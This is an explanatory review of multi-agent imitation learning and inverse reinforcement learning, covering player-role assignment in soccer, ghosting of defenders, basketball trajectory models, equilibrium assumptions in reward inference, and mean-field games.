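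| Player | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | -1 | -2 | -9 |
| B | -1.5 | -6 | -8 |
| C | -9 | -5 | -1 |

A and B both fit best on the left. If the program took the players in order, A would get the left role, B would have to take the centre, and C would go to the right, for a total of $-1 - 6 - 1 = -8$. The best matching puts A in the centre, B on the left and C on the right, for a total of $-2 - 1.5 - 1 = -4.5$. A's score falls by 1, but B's rises by 4.5. The second matching has about 33 times the likelihood of the first.

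With ten players there are more than 3.6 million possible matchings. The Kuhn-Munkres algorithm, also known as the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best one without trying them all. It works with costs, which in this example are the log-likelihoods with their signs reversed. Subtracting the same number from a whole row or column lowers the cost of every complete matching equally, so it doesn't change which one is cheapest. The algorithm therefore subtracts the lowest cost in each row (1 for A, 1.5 for B and 1 for C), then the lowest remaining cost in each column (1 for the centre and 0 for the others):

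| Player | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 0 |

No cost is below zero, so a complete matching that uses only zeros must have the lowest total cost. B can have only the left role, which leaves the centre for A and the right for C. If the zeros had not allowed a complete matching, the algorithm would have kept adjusting rows and columns until they did.

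The matching makes each player's role depend on everyone else's. A's own movements fit the left slightly better than the centre, but A gets the centre role because B is also in the team. *Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football* (2025) builds this dependence into the probability model by treating the arrangement of all players in a frame as one random permutation. There are so many permutations that the model assumes only a few of them occur. Its roles are identifiable only up to relabelling, so the data cannot determine which role should be number 3.

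Other methods match players by distance. *Fine-Grained Retrieval of Sports Plays using Tree-Based Alignment of Trajectories* (2017) uses the Euclidean distance between each player and each place in a template formation. Likelihoods can also account for how widely a role ranges. For example, a player might be 15 metres from the centre of each of two roles. If positions have a standard deviation of 5 metres in each direction for one role and 15 metres for the other, the wide-ranging role is about six times as likely to produce that position.

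Although the hidden Markov model allows players to change roles, the matching assigns each whole trajectory to one policy. Suppose A plays on the left for 30 frames and in the centre for 20, while B does the opposite. If each frame has a log-likelihood of -1 in the role a player is filling and -3 in the other, A scores $-30 - 60 = -90$ on the left and $-90 - 20 = -110$ in the centre. B's scores are the reverse. The matching therefore assigns A to the left role, and the left policy also has to learn from A's 20 frames in the centre. Le and colleagues note that the most likely sequence of roles can be used as an additional input, which would indicate when the left policy's player has moved to the centre.

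The cost that Le and colleagues print in their paper is not the log-likelihood with its sign reversed. It is the likelihood multiplied by the log-likelihood. If $L$ is the log-likelihood of a trajectory in a role, the two costs are

$$-L \quad \text{(usual cost)}, \qquad e^{L} L \quad \text{(printed cost)}$$

*Continuous football player tracking from discrete broadcast data* (2023) uses the first, since minimising it gives the matching with the highest overall likelihood. The printed cost gives the same answer for the three players above, but it can fail with longer trajectories because log-likelihoods add up over frames and can easily become much more negative. If every number in the first table were lower by 100, the best matching by likelihood would stay the same, with a total of -304.5 against -308 for taking the players in order, but the printed cost would favour taking them in order.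 Multiplying by such small likelihoods makes the best-fitting pairs determine nearly all of the total cost, so B's poor fit in the centre has little effect on it.

A change of units can even make the algorithm prefer a worse fit. The likelihood of a continuous position is a density, which can be greater than 1 if the program measures distances in large units, making its logarithm positive. Under the printed formula, a log-likelihood of 2 would have a cost of about 14.8 and a log-likelihood of 1 a cost of about 2.7, and the algorithm favours the lower cost. Le and colleagues write that they want each role to go to the player most likely to be filling it. The usual cost serves that aim much better, and their program may not have used the printed formula.

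### Should role assignments be certain or uncertain?

The printed cost comes from the entropy term in the objective. The program minimises an objective that subtracts $\lambda H(\mathcal{A} \mid \mathcal{D})$, so higher entropy counts as an improvement. Le and colleagues describe the role-assignment half of their loop as maximising this entropy. But they also write that their objective can be seen as maximising the mutual information between the roles and the trajectories, which would require minimising it.

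Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

$$I(\mathcal{A}; \mathcal{D}) = H(\mathcal{A}) - H(\mathcal{A} \mid \mathcal{D})$$

The first term is the uncertainty about a player's role before seeing the trajectories, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For three equally common roles, the first term is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the trajectories determine every role, the remaining entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1.1. If they give no information about roles, the remaining entropy is 1.1 and the mutual information is 0. Maximising mutual information favours the first case, while the entropy term in the objective favours the second, in which the program cannot identify the left defender.

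Le and colleagues cite Gomes, Krause and Perona's *Discriminative Clustering by Regularized Information Maximization* for the connection to mutual information. Its method sorts unlabelled data into clearly separated classes of roughly equal size while keeping the classifier simple. *Discriminative Entropy Clustering* (2023) gives the corresponding loss as the average entropy of the individual classifications minus the entropy of their average, plus a penalty on the size of the network's parameters. Minimising this loss makes each classification more certain and spreads the data across the classes.

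For soccer, the matching already balances the roles, since it fills each one once per sequence. Mutual information can then increase only if the role assignments become more certain, so the entropy term should have the opposite sign. The works that Le and colleagues cite when they introduce the term don't settle which sign is right, because one is about minimising entropy and another is about maximum entropy estimation.

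The step from the entropy to the printed cost has a further problem. An entropy requires the probability of each role given a trajectory, and these probabilities add up to 1. Le and colleagues instead use the likelihood of the trajectory given each role, and these likelihoods need not add up to 1. Lowering the printed cost therefore does not necessarily raise the entropy of the role assignment.

The second term of the evidence lower bound is the entropy of $q$, which rewards uncertainty and so discourages the role model from being more confident than the data justify. The first term counteracts this by rewarding roles and parameters that explain the trajectories well. If a player is equally likely to be a left or a centre defender, the bound is higher when $q$ gives both roles a substantial probability.

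The sign of the entropy term may make little practical difference, because its weight $\lambda$ does not appear in any step of the algorithm. Policy training reduces the imitation error, the role model maximises the evidence lower bound, and the matching can use ordinary log-likelihoods. A program built from these three parts would work without the entropy term, but it would no longer minimise the objective Le and colleagues wrote down.

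## How well does role inference work, and what have later models of team play changed?

Le and colleagues tested role inference on a simulated hunt and on professional soccer. They could check the inferred roles against known ones only in the hunt, because they had designed its roles themselves.

### A hunt with four roles

In the hunt, four predators chase one prey on a grid whose opposite edges join up. Each animal can move one square or stay put at each step, and the predators succeed only if they surround the prey on all four sides within 50 steps. Each expert predator had learned to always attack from one particular side, through a reward of 1 for being next to the prey on that side and 0 anywhere else.

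Le and colleagues recorded 1,000 games for training and 100 for testing, and hid the experts' roles from the program. They then trained two teams of imitators with DAgger, with the experts supplying the corrections. One team used inferred roles, and the other used an arbitrary numbering of the experts in each game, so predator 1 might attack from the right in one game and from above in the next.

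The second team did so badly that the researchers gave it an easier prey, which had to move last at every step. The table shows how often each team failed and how many steps its successful hunts took on average.

| Team | Normal prey | Easier prey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% failed, 18.3 steps | – |
| Copies with inferred roles | 8% failed, 22 steps | None failed, about as fast as the experts |
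| Copies with arbitrary roles | Almost all failed | 70% failed, 42 steps |

When roles are assigned arbitrarily, every policy learns from experts that attacked from all four sides. If four predators each picked a side at random, they would cover all four only 9 per cent of the time. Even with more training, the team never improved on its first round.

Consistent roles clearly matter in this game, but they were not very hard to find, because there were exactly four and each predator kept the same one throughout. In a successful game, the side where a predator ended up presumably revealed its role, so a much simpler program could have sorted most of the recordings. The hunt also didn't test whether the method can follow players who swap roles.

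### Ten defenders

Le and colleagues took their soccer data from 45 games in a European professional league. They extracted 7,500 passages of play, averaging just under 18 seconds each and totalling about 1.3 million frames. Each passage included the trajectories of ten defending players. The researchers then ran simulated defenders against the recorded attacks and measured the average distance between the simulated and real defenders.

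Copies with inferred roles stayed much closer to the real players than copies without inferred roles. Ten separate policies, each of which could still see the whole pitch, were nearly as accurate as a single centralised network that moved all ten players.

Joint training was essential. When Le and colleagues trained each policy with recorded teammates instead of learned ones, the error was so large that they left it out of their main graph. With joint training, the error grew less than proportionally with passage length, even for passages longer than the five-second sequences used in training. That is encouraging, although the error would also be limited for a defender who simply kept his place in the formation.

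The inferred roles also looked plausible. Their typical positions resembled a common soccer formation, and players in four of the ten roles seldom switched to another. Errors were generally higher in the roles that players swapped most, but players in the stable roles also moved around the least, which alone would make them easier to predict.

Le and colleagues had no long-term measure of success for soccer, so they judged the copies by distance and by watching them play. Distance measures the size of an error but not its effect on play. A last defender who stands a metre too deep can keep an attacker onside, while a winger five metres out of place on the far side may make no difference. The researchers did not test whether the copied defence would concede more goals than the real one. They also did not compare their method with matching players to roles once before training, as the ghosting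 system had done, so it is unclear how much repeatedly revising the roles contributed.

### What would an average defence have done?

Le and colleagues trained the ghosting system on 100 games, and its ghosts were on average about 4 metres from the real players. Simpler methods that ignored the build-up of errors were often 20 to 30 metres out. The network also took the defending team's identity as an input, so it could produce ghosts of a particular team as well as of the league average.

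In one example, Fulham scored against Swansea after a counter-attack and a rebound. The researchers used a separate model to estimate the chance of a goal from the positions of the players and the ball. The chance was 69.1 per cent against Swansea's actual defence, 71.8 per cent against the average ghosts and 41.7 per cent against ghosts of Manchester City, which had a defender far enough back to challenge for the rebound.

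Le and colleagues repeated this for 6,020 open-play shots from a whole season. They started the ghosts in the real defenders' positions ten seconds before each shot and added up the estimated chances of a goal at the end of each sequence. The average ghosts would have conceded 474 goals, compared with the actual 494. This is weak evidence of better defending, because if every shot had the same chance of going in, luck alone would make the season's total vary by about 21 goals. A fairer comparison would also have used estimated chances for the real defenders.

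The researchers also ran ghosts of all 20 teams through the same shots. The number of goals each team's ghosts would have conceded had a correlation of 0.618 with the number the team conceded. This suggests that the ghosts partly reflected how well each team defended. With only 20 teams, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.83.

These tests keep the attackers and the ball on their recorded paths. In the Fulham example, ghosts reached the first shooter in time to challenge him. That might have prevented the rebound, but the ball still rebounded to the scorer. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses cases where the ghosts would have ended the attack. It also misses cases where the attackers would have found a better option against the new defence.

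Imitation can therefore support a counterfactual claim about where a typical defence would have moved against exactly the same attack, but only if the ghosts stay in situations similar to those in the recordings. Predicting whether there would have been a goal also requires a model of how the attackers would respond.

The ghosts are trained only to resemble recorded defenders, including those who were about to concede, so they may not show the best place to defend. Get Goalside's *Research in Focus* (2022), a commentary on the system, nevertheless describes them as showing where players should be for the best chance of preventing a goal. Le and colleagues invite this reading with a caption that describes the average ghosts as where Swansea's defenders "should have been". In the season they studied, the two teams that strayed furthest from the average ghosts were those that conceded the fewest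 and the most goals, so being far from a ghost is not necessarily a mistake.

The idea has spread to other sports. *Simulating Defensive Trajectories in American Football for Predicting League Average Defensive Movements* (Schmid, Blauberger and Lames, 2021) used multi-agent imitation learning to compare defenders with a simulated league average.

### Shared intentions in basketball

A ghost makes a single prediction. This is a problem when a player has several good options, because the network tends to average them, as it does when its training data mix different roles. Later models therefore produce a range of possible futures, and they need some way to make the players' choices fit together.

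Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Multi-Agent Trajectories using Programmatic Weak Supervision*, coordinated basketball players through "macro-intents". They divided half of the court into 90 boxes and used a short program to label each attacker, at every moment, with the next box in which he would stand still. The labels for all five attackers together form the shared macro-intent $g_t$. To generate a new play, the model repeats two steps:

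$$g_t \sim p(g_t \mid g_{<t}, x_{t-1}), \qquad x_t^k \sim p_k(x_t^k \mid x_{<t}, g_t)$$

The macro-intent model first generates destinations, called macro-intents, for the whole team from earlier destinations and the players' last positions $x_{t-1}$. It then generates the next position $x_t^k$ of each player $k$ from the team's past positions and everyone's destinations. Changing one player's path and destination shifted another player's likely destinations so that the two occupied different areas. The players still had to be in a consistent order, so macro-intents supplemented role matching rather than replacing it.

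Fourteen professional sports analysts compared plays generated by Zhan and colleagues' model with plays from simpler models. They preferred Zhan and colleagues' model in all 25 comparisons with a model that treated the team as one large agent. Against separate models for each player, it won 15 comparisons, tied 4 and lost 6. Its players were out of bounds in 15.5 per cent of frames, compared with 33.8 per cent for the separate models and 2.2 per cent in real games. Zhan and colleagues' model and the separate models gave almost the same likelihood to real plays, so comparing likelihoods alone would not have revealed the difference.

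The researchers also tried to let a model discover macro-intents without labels by maximising their mutual information with the trajectories, the quantity that Le and colleagues had linked to their own objective. The trained model did not use the macro-intents. In a test with simulated flocks, the labels worked well, but they in effect specified whether each flock's members attracted or repelled one another. These experiments show that shared intentions can coordinate generated players, but a person had to define what counts as an intention.

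A macro-intent records where a player next stopped, which may not be where he intended to go, because a defender may have blocked his way. Zhan and colleagues left the defenders and the ball out of the model, so it could not distinguish a planned stop from a forced one. The model predicts destinations and movements but does not estimate what makes a destination worth reaching.

### Networks that ignore the order of players

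If inconsistent order causes so much trouble, it may be better to use a network for which order makes no difference. Yeh, Schwing and colleagues (2019), in *Diverse Generation for Multi-agent Sports Games*, did this with a graph network, which represents each player as a node and links every pair. At each step, the network computes a message for each link and adds up the messages that reach each player:

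$$e_{ij} = f_e(v_i, v_j), \qquad o_i = f_v\left(\sum_j e_{ij}\right)$$

Here $v_i$ describes player $i$'s movements so far, $e_{ij}$ is the message between players $i$ and $j$, and $o_i$ is what the network uses to predict player $i$'s next movement. Because the functions $f_e$ and $f_v$ are the same for all players and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, listing the players in a different order only changes the order of the predictions.

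As in a swarMDP, all players share one set of rules but can behave differently. When two players swap places, the network can respond immediately without reassigning their roles. Yeh and colleagues added labels that distinguish players from the ball, which moves quite differently.

Each model received ten frames of an attack and generated ten possible versions of the next 40. The table gives the average distance between the real positions and those in the best of the ten versions. All models used the same kind of random variation.

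| Model | Basketball (feet) | Soccer (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Players in random order | 9.59 | 3.97 |
| Players sorted into roles by a template | 9.02 | 3.38 |
| Graph network without links between players | 8.87 | 3.11 |
| Graph network with all links | 8.26 | 3.07 |

The graph network had the lowest error in both sports. The soccer recordings came from the same collection that Le and colleagues had used. In soccer, the network's advantage shrank when Yeh and colleagues removed the random variation, leaving an error of 3.05 metres, compared with 3.17 metres for sorted players. Doing without roles therefore makes a soccer model only slightly more accurate over four seconds, but it also removes the separate step of assigning them.

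Removing every link between the players raised the error in soccer by only 4 centimetres. Players mostly keep moving as they were over such a short time, so a model can estimate their positions closely while using almost no information about their teammates. Low error is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned how a team coordinates.

Yeh and colleagues also redirected a basketball pass to a different player. With the full graph network, the new receiver ran towards the ball, while with the other models he kept to his original path. This is a more direct sign of coordination than a small difference in distance, but it was a single illustrated example. It also has the same limitation as ghosting, because no recording shows what the players would have done.

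*Improved Structural Discovery and Representation Learning of Multi-Agent Data* accepts that graph networks predict better on most measures, but argues that role alignment is still valuable because it gives insight into how a group is organised. Inferred roles are easier to interpret than the messages in a graph network because an observer can match the roles to areas of the pitch.

### Scoring the team as a whole

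The usual way of scoring several predictions can completely hide poor coordination. Suppose one defender presses the ball while another holds back, and a model makes two predictions, one in which both press and one in which both hold back. If the score takes the best prediction for each player separately, the error is zero, even though neither prediction has the combination that occurred.

Teoh (2025), in *Coherent Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting in Team Sports with CausalTraj*, recommends scoring whole scenarios instead. If $d_{ij}$ is the average distance between player $i$'s real path and the path in prediction $j$, the two scores for $N$ players are

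$$\text{separate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j d_{ij}, \qquad \text{joint} = \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_{ij}$$

In the example, the joint error is 2 metres, because each prediction is right about one defender and 4 metres wrong about the other.

CausalTraj, Teoh's own model, predicts the next movement of all the players and the ball together, then uses the result to predict the movement after that. At each step it produces eight possible patterns of movement for the whole group. In one, the first defender might press while the second holds back, and in another they might do the reverse. Because the model selects one pattern for everyone, it can avoid sending both defenders forward. It doesn't use roles, and its input identifies only the ball and which team each player is on.

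Over four seconds of professional basketball, CausalTraj had a joint error of 1.34 metres, compared with 1.63 for the best earlier model in the test. On the separate score, an earlier model, MoFlow, did better, with 0.71 metres to CausalTraj's 0.77. The ranking therefore depends on whether the models are judged on individual players or on the team. In American football, with 22 players, the joint error fell much less, from 1.16 to 1.12 yards over two seconds.

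A model with a good joint score can still produce unrealistic play. Teoh reports that some of CausalTraj's players are implausibly far from the ball they are carrying, and that the ball sometimes hits the edge of the court as if it were a wall. CausalTraj predicts only movement and does not infer what either team is trying to achieve.

### Tactics with a chosen aim

In other recent systems, the user supplies the aim. *TacticAI* (2023) uses a graph network to analyse corner kicks. A coach chooses an outcome, such as a shot or no shot, and the system adjusts the players' positions and velocities to suit it.

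*TacEleven* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration with the French club AJ Auxerre, extended this approach to open play. Its generator learned from more than a million examples, each pairing a description of an event, such as a pass to a named player, with the movements of everyone on the pitch. Given the play so far, it produces a possible continuation for each of several events. A multimodal language model then picks the continuation that best fits a general instruction, such as to play aggressively. Repeating these steps produces a longer attack.

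Unlike Le and colleagues' ghosts, the opponents in these simulations move in response to the new play, and some intercept passes. Their reactions come from recordings of professional matches, so they may not be the best answer to an unfamiliar tactic. Zhao and colleagues evaluated the attacks by estimating the chance of a goal, which rose by 1.7 percentage points over a multi-step attack under an aggressive instruction and fell by 0.3 points under a conservative one.

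They also gave a questionnaire to 36 people, including coaches and analysts from Auxerre, who rated 52.5 per cent of the multi-step tactics as usable in elite soccer. This is a more relevant test than distance from a recorded path, since a new tactic is supposed to differ from what the players did. But some of the raters worked for the club that had helped to develop the system, and nobody had tried the tactics in a match. The system's success also does not show whether it could work out a team's aim from its play, because the instruction already contains the aim.

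Researchers also still work on imitation. *TacSIm* (2026) introduces a benchmark for imitating soccer tactics that combines player trajectories from Premier League broadcasts with a classification of tactical phases. The phases let researchers compare a model with real teams in similar situations, but a model can match a team's style without inferring the team's reward.

Researchers who want to infer that reward have to return to inverse reinforcement learning. *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Rahimian and Toka that used this method to infer attacking and defensive strategies in soccer.

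## What changes when members have interests of their own?

Attackers and defenders in a soccer match have opposing aims, so an observer trying to infer those aims has to estimate at least two rewards. Researchers had begun studying such groups before the 2017 swarm paper.

Natarajan and colleagues (2010) inferred a separate reward for each of several agents, which a central controller could use to coordinate them. But Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, point out that this model did not deal with interactions among the agents. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) modelled interactions, but only in games where each agent acts once.

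Reddy and colleagues (2012) moved on to games with many steps. They inferred the agents' rewards one at a time, assuming that all of them were playing a Nash equilibrium. This made the inference decentralised, but each agent still chose its actions based on the state of the whole game, which a bird in a flock can't observe. The method also assumed that no agent's reward depended on what the others did. In 2014, Lin, Beling and Cogill circulated a method for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

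### The inferred reward depends on the assumed equilibrium

These methods all start from an assumption about how the players respond to each other. Lin and colleagues' 2018 paper shows how much this assumption matters. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they each get 2. A hunter who chooses hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets nothing.

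Suppose an observer who doesn't know these payoffs sees both hunters go for hare. This is a Nash equilibrium, as it is when both defenders hold back. Lin and colleagues study five narrower assumptions that an observer might make. The table shows whether each would let the observer infer the hunters' true payoffs.

| Assumption | What it says about the players | Allows the true payoffs? |
|---|---|---|
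| Utilitarian cooperative strategy | They maximise their total payoff, even if one of them loses by it | No |
| Coordination equilibrium | Each gets the highest payoff that the game offers her | No |
| Adversarial equilibrium | Neither gains by switching alone, and neither is hurt if the other switches | Yes |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | They play the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | No |
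| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The same, but they can also coordinate through a shared signal, such as a traffic light | No |

Under four of the five assumptions, the observer would have to conclude that two hares are worth at least as much as a shared stag. More recordings of the same behaviour would not correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues write that the observer must know the type of equilibrium beforehand, because the players' actions do not reveal it.

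For most of these assumptions, Lin and colleagues derive linear inequalities that the rewards must satisfy, much like Ng and Russell's condition for a single agent. For the two utilitarian equilibria, they know of no linear condition that singles out the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. They therefore require only that the behaviour is an equilibrium of the relevant type, and they favour rewards under which its total payoff is close to that of full cooperation.

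The methods were tested on small grids where two players walk home and receive a reward on arrival. The programs received both players' policies and the type of equilibrium as input. When the players cooperated on the first grid, the method that assumed cooperation had an error of 0.0015, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. The error was 0.061 for a single-agent method that treated the other player as part of the environment, and 0.104 for Reddy and colleagues' method, which assumed a Nash equilibrium.

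Assuming the wrong equilibrium does not explain all of that difference. When the players followed a Nash equilibrium, Reddy and colleagues' method still had an error of 0.104, while Lin and colleagues' had none. The two methods also differ in how they select among the rewards that fit, and this evidently mattered a great deal.

A simplified soccer game between two players shows the same thing. The reward for a shot is the player's own belief about the chance of scoring. Lin and colleagues inferred rewards in three cases, assuming the same adversarial equilibrium in each but giving the program more information each time. They used the inferred rewards to train a new player, which then played 5,000 games against one trained on the true rewards. When the program was given only the information that having the ball is good, the new player never won and lost 32 per cent of the games. When it was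 also given the information that the value of a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, the new player won 20 per cent and lost 25 per cent, with the rest drawn. When the rough location of the goals was added, the two players were about equal.

### What a crowd wants and what its members want

Lin and colleagues suggest that in a busy stock market, one trader can be modelled with all the others treated as part of the environment, because the effects of so many traders largely cancel out. A market with a few dominant traders has to be modelled as a game with separate players. In a third case, no single person in a crowd has much influence, but everyone responds to what the crowd does, as drivers respond to traffic.

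Mean-field games describe very large populations of agents with their own interests. They replace the individual agents with the mean field $\mu$, the distribution of states across the population. In traffic, $\mu$ could be the share of drivers on each road at each time. One driver's choice has no noticeable effect on $\mu$, but $\mu$ affects everyone's travel time.

Let $J(\mu, \pi)$ be the return that one agent can expect from the policy $\pi$ in a population with the distribution $\mu$, and let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the distribution that results if everyone follows $\pi$. A mean-field Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\mu^*, \pi^*)$ with

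$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\mu^*, \pi), \qquad \mu^* = \Phi(\pi^*)$$

The left-hand condition requires that no agent can do better in the existing crowd by changing its policy, and the right-hand condition requires that the crowd consists of agents who follow that policy. The swarm method's symmetric equilibrium is much the same, except that its agents respond only to what they can observe nearby.

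A cooperative population would instead choose the social optimum, which is the policy that maximises $J(\Phi(\pi), \pi)$, taking into account that the crowd changes along with the policy. Yang and colleagues (2018) in effect assumed that the observed crowd had reached this optimum. They treated the population as a single decision maker whose state is the distribution $\mu$ and whose reward is the population's average reward, so they could apply ordinary single-agent IRL.

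Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, object that this is correct only if the agents are fully cooperative. They compare two ways of scoring a candidate reward against the recorded crowd $(\mu_E, \pi_E)$:

$$\text{population level:} \quad J(\mu_E, \pi_E) - \max_{\pi} J(\Phi(\pi), \pi)$$

$$\text{individual level:} \quad J(\mu_E, \pi_E) - \max_{\pi} J(\mu_E, \pi)$$

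Both scores reach their maximum of zero when the reward explains the recording. At the population level, this means the recorded crowd does at least as well as any other crowd. At the individual level, it means a typical member does at least as well as it could by changing its own policy while everyone else kept theirs.

Suppose drivers can take a town road or a bypass. The bypass takes 20 minutes however many people use it. The town road takes 10 minutes when empty, but drivers dislike crowded roads. If a share $x$ of them takes the town road, the trip feels to each of them like $10 + kx$ minutes, where $k$ is the strength of this dislike. The true value of $k$ is 20, and it is the only thing the observer doesn't know.

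If every driver picks the road that suits them best, half will take the town road, because at $x = 0.5$ both roads feel like 20 minutes. An observer who uses the individual-level score reasons that the two roads must feel equally long, solves $10 + 0.5k = 20$, and correctly gets $k = 20$.

At the population level, the observer assumes that this split minimises the average cost, $x(10 + kx) + 20(1 - x)$, which is lowest when $2kx = 10$. A split at $x = 0.5$ therefore implies $k = 10$, and the observer concludes that drivers mind crowding half as much as they really do.

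This mistake would lead a traffic planner to believe that the existing split could not be improved, even though moving half of the drivers on the town road to the bypass would reduce the average cost from 20 minutes to 18.75. If the planner later treated the wrong value of $k$ as each driver's own preference, the forecast would also be bad, because drivers with $k = 10$ would all take the town road.

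The population-level model can still predict the effects of some changes correctly. If roadworks lengthen the bypass to 25 minutes, it predicts that three quarters of the drivers will take the town road. The true preferences lead to the same split, since $10 + 20 \times 0.75 = 25$. Accurate traffic forecasts therefore do not show that a model has the right reward.

Chen and colleagues write that if a game has only one equilibrium, that equilibrium is also the social optimum. The two roads are a counterexample. Their only equilibrium is at $x = 0.5$, but the social optimum is at $x = 0.25$, where any driver on the bypass could save five minutes by switching. The objection to the population-level method therefore applies more widely than Chen and colleagues suggest.

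The same problem may affect the swarm method. Šošić and colleagues look for an equilibrium when they update the policy, but their max-margin update then compares the whole recorded swarm with swarms in which every agent follows a rival policy. If a rival swarm put only a quarter of the drivers on the town road, it would do better than the recorded drivers under their true reward, so the update would favour a different reward. The flocking and magnetism experiments would not have exposed this problem, because neither expert was maximising a known reward.

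### Testing inference from individual behaviour

Chen and colleagues' own method, mean field IRL (MFIRL), estimates the crowd's distribution by counting how often the recorded agents are in each state. It then repeatedly adjusts a reward function to raise the individual-level score, finding the best response to the recorded crowd by working backwards from the last time step. Because the crowd stays fixed throughout, the program never has to search for an equilibrium. MFIRL uses a neural network as the reward and lets the policy change over time, neither of which the original swarm method allowed.

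They tested MFIRL on five simulated games with 100 agents each. In one of them, firms decide whether to pay for better products. If $s$ is a firm's quality, from 0 to 9, $\bar{s}$ is the average quality in the market, and $a$ is 1 if the firm invests and 0 otherwise, its reward at each step is

$$r = 0.03\,s - 0.2\,\bar{s} - 0.2\,a$$

A firm with a poor product benefits from investing, because one payment raises its quality for the rest of the game. But if every firm improves by one point, each gains 0.03 and loses 0.2. An observer who assumed that the firms were acting in their collective interest would probably explain the investment by inferring that higher average quality is good for them.

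Chen and colleagues then changed the rules of each game and compared how a cooperative population would behave under the learned and true rewards. They compared social optima because these are more likely than equilibria to be unique. In the investment game, the policy based on MFIRL's reward deviated from the correct one by 0.31, compared with 1.13 for the population-level method. In a game about malware, the deviations were 0.41 and 1.47. They were much closer in a version of rock-paper-scissors, at 7.09 and 7.55. In the two games where the recorded agents had cooperated, both methods worked about equally well, but MFIRL needed fewer recordings because each run gave it 100 individual trajectories to learn from, while the population-level method got only one trajectory of the crowd.

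The results for the investment game need some caution. By the printed formula, a market where nobody ever invests would return about $-30$, but Chen and colleagues report $-35$ for the true reward's social optimum. Either they used a different formula or they did not find the optimum. The two methods' returns were also similar, at $-35.5$ and $-35.9$, so the large difference between the policies had little effect on what the firms earned.

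One of the five games is about congestion, but it could not have shown the bias. Its agents choose between left and right, and both sides are equally good when equally full, so an even split is both the equilibrium and the social optimum.

Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among those that score zero. This is a weak guarantee, because a reward that is zero everywhere also scores zero. They acknowledge that several rewards may fit and do not try to find them all.

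### Choosing the least committed explanation

Later papers on mean-field games deal with this ambiguity through the principle of maximum causal entropy, where "causal" means that each action can depend on the past but not on the future. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, fix the crowd at its recorded distribution $\mu_E$. They then look for the most random policy that leaves $\mu_E$ unchanged if everyone follows it and has the same feature expectations (discounted totals of the features) as the recorded agents.

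The resulting policy is an equilibrium under the true reward, even if the program never identifies that reward. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy that matches the recorded policy's feature expectations also matches its return, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The recorded policy earns the most that any individual can in this crowd, so the new one does too. The new policy also maintains the crowd, so it meets both conditions for an equilibrium.

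This argument fails if the features are too simple to express the true reward. Suppose that drivers prefer the motorway in the suburbs and side streets in the centre. A reward that adds one number for the location and another for the type of road cannot represent this, because it ranks the roads in the same order everywhere. Anahtarci and colleagues therefore use a kernel $k(z, z_i)$, which measures the similarity between two situations, and write the reward as

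$$r(z) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(z, z_i)$$

Each situation $z$ combines an agent's state, its action and the distribution of the crowd. The kernel method can give "motorway in the suburbs" a high reward without doing the same for "motorway in the centre". In a simulated traffic game where preferences reversed between the suburbs and the centre, its error in recovering the policy was less than a tenth of the error with a linear reward that had about as many parameters.

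*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents who care equally about all future steps. This may be more realistic for commuters, who make the same journey every day and have no obvious reason to value this week's journeys more than next month's. It also makes the mathematics harder, because it removes the guarantee of convergence that discounting provides. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, each pass of the usual calculation shrinks the largest error in the estimated values by at least 10 per cent, so the estimates must converge.

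Alkır and colleagues restore it by subtracting from the transition probabilities a part that is common to all states and actions. If this part is 10 per cent, the remaining probabilities add up to 0.9 and affect errors in the same way as a discount factor of 0.9. In simulations of malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the experts'.

Both papers mainly show that a program can reproduce the crowd's behaviour using a flexible reward and a method guaranteed to converge. They assume that the crowd's distribution and the feature expectations are known exactly. Anahtarci and colleagues leave the effects of limited data to future work.

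### A separate reward for every agent

All the drivers in a mean-field game have the same reward function, although each cares only about his own journey. A shared reward function doesn't suit opponents such as a pursuer and a fugitive, or a striker and a goalkeeper. Song and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) introduced MAGAIL, which learns a separate policy for each agent in a general Markov game. It extends generative adversarial imitation learning, the technique Agunloye and colleagues applied to drones, in which each imitating policy has to fool a classifier called a discriminator.

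In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) wanted to recover the agents' rewards as well. MAGAIL's discriminators couldn't provide these if the copies were perfect because, as with the copied drones, every action would get the same 0.5 probability of coming from an expert. Yu and colleagues designed MA-AIRL to yield a usable reward even in that case.

Their method begins with a model of imperfect players. Given what the others are doing, player $i$ chooses action $a_i$ with probability

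$$P_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,\, a_{-i})}}{\sum_{a_i'} e^{\lambda r_i(a_i',\, a_{-i})}}$$

In this logistic best response, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other players' actions, and $\lambda$ determines how reliably a player picks the better option. At $\lambda = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches an exact best response.

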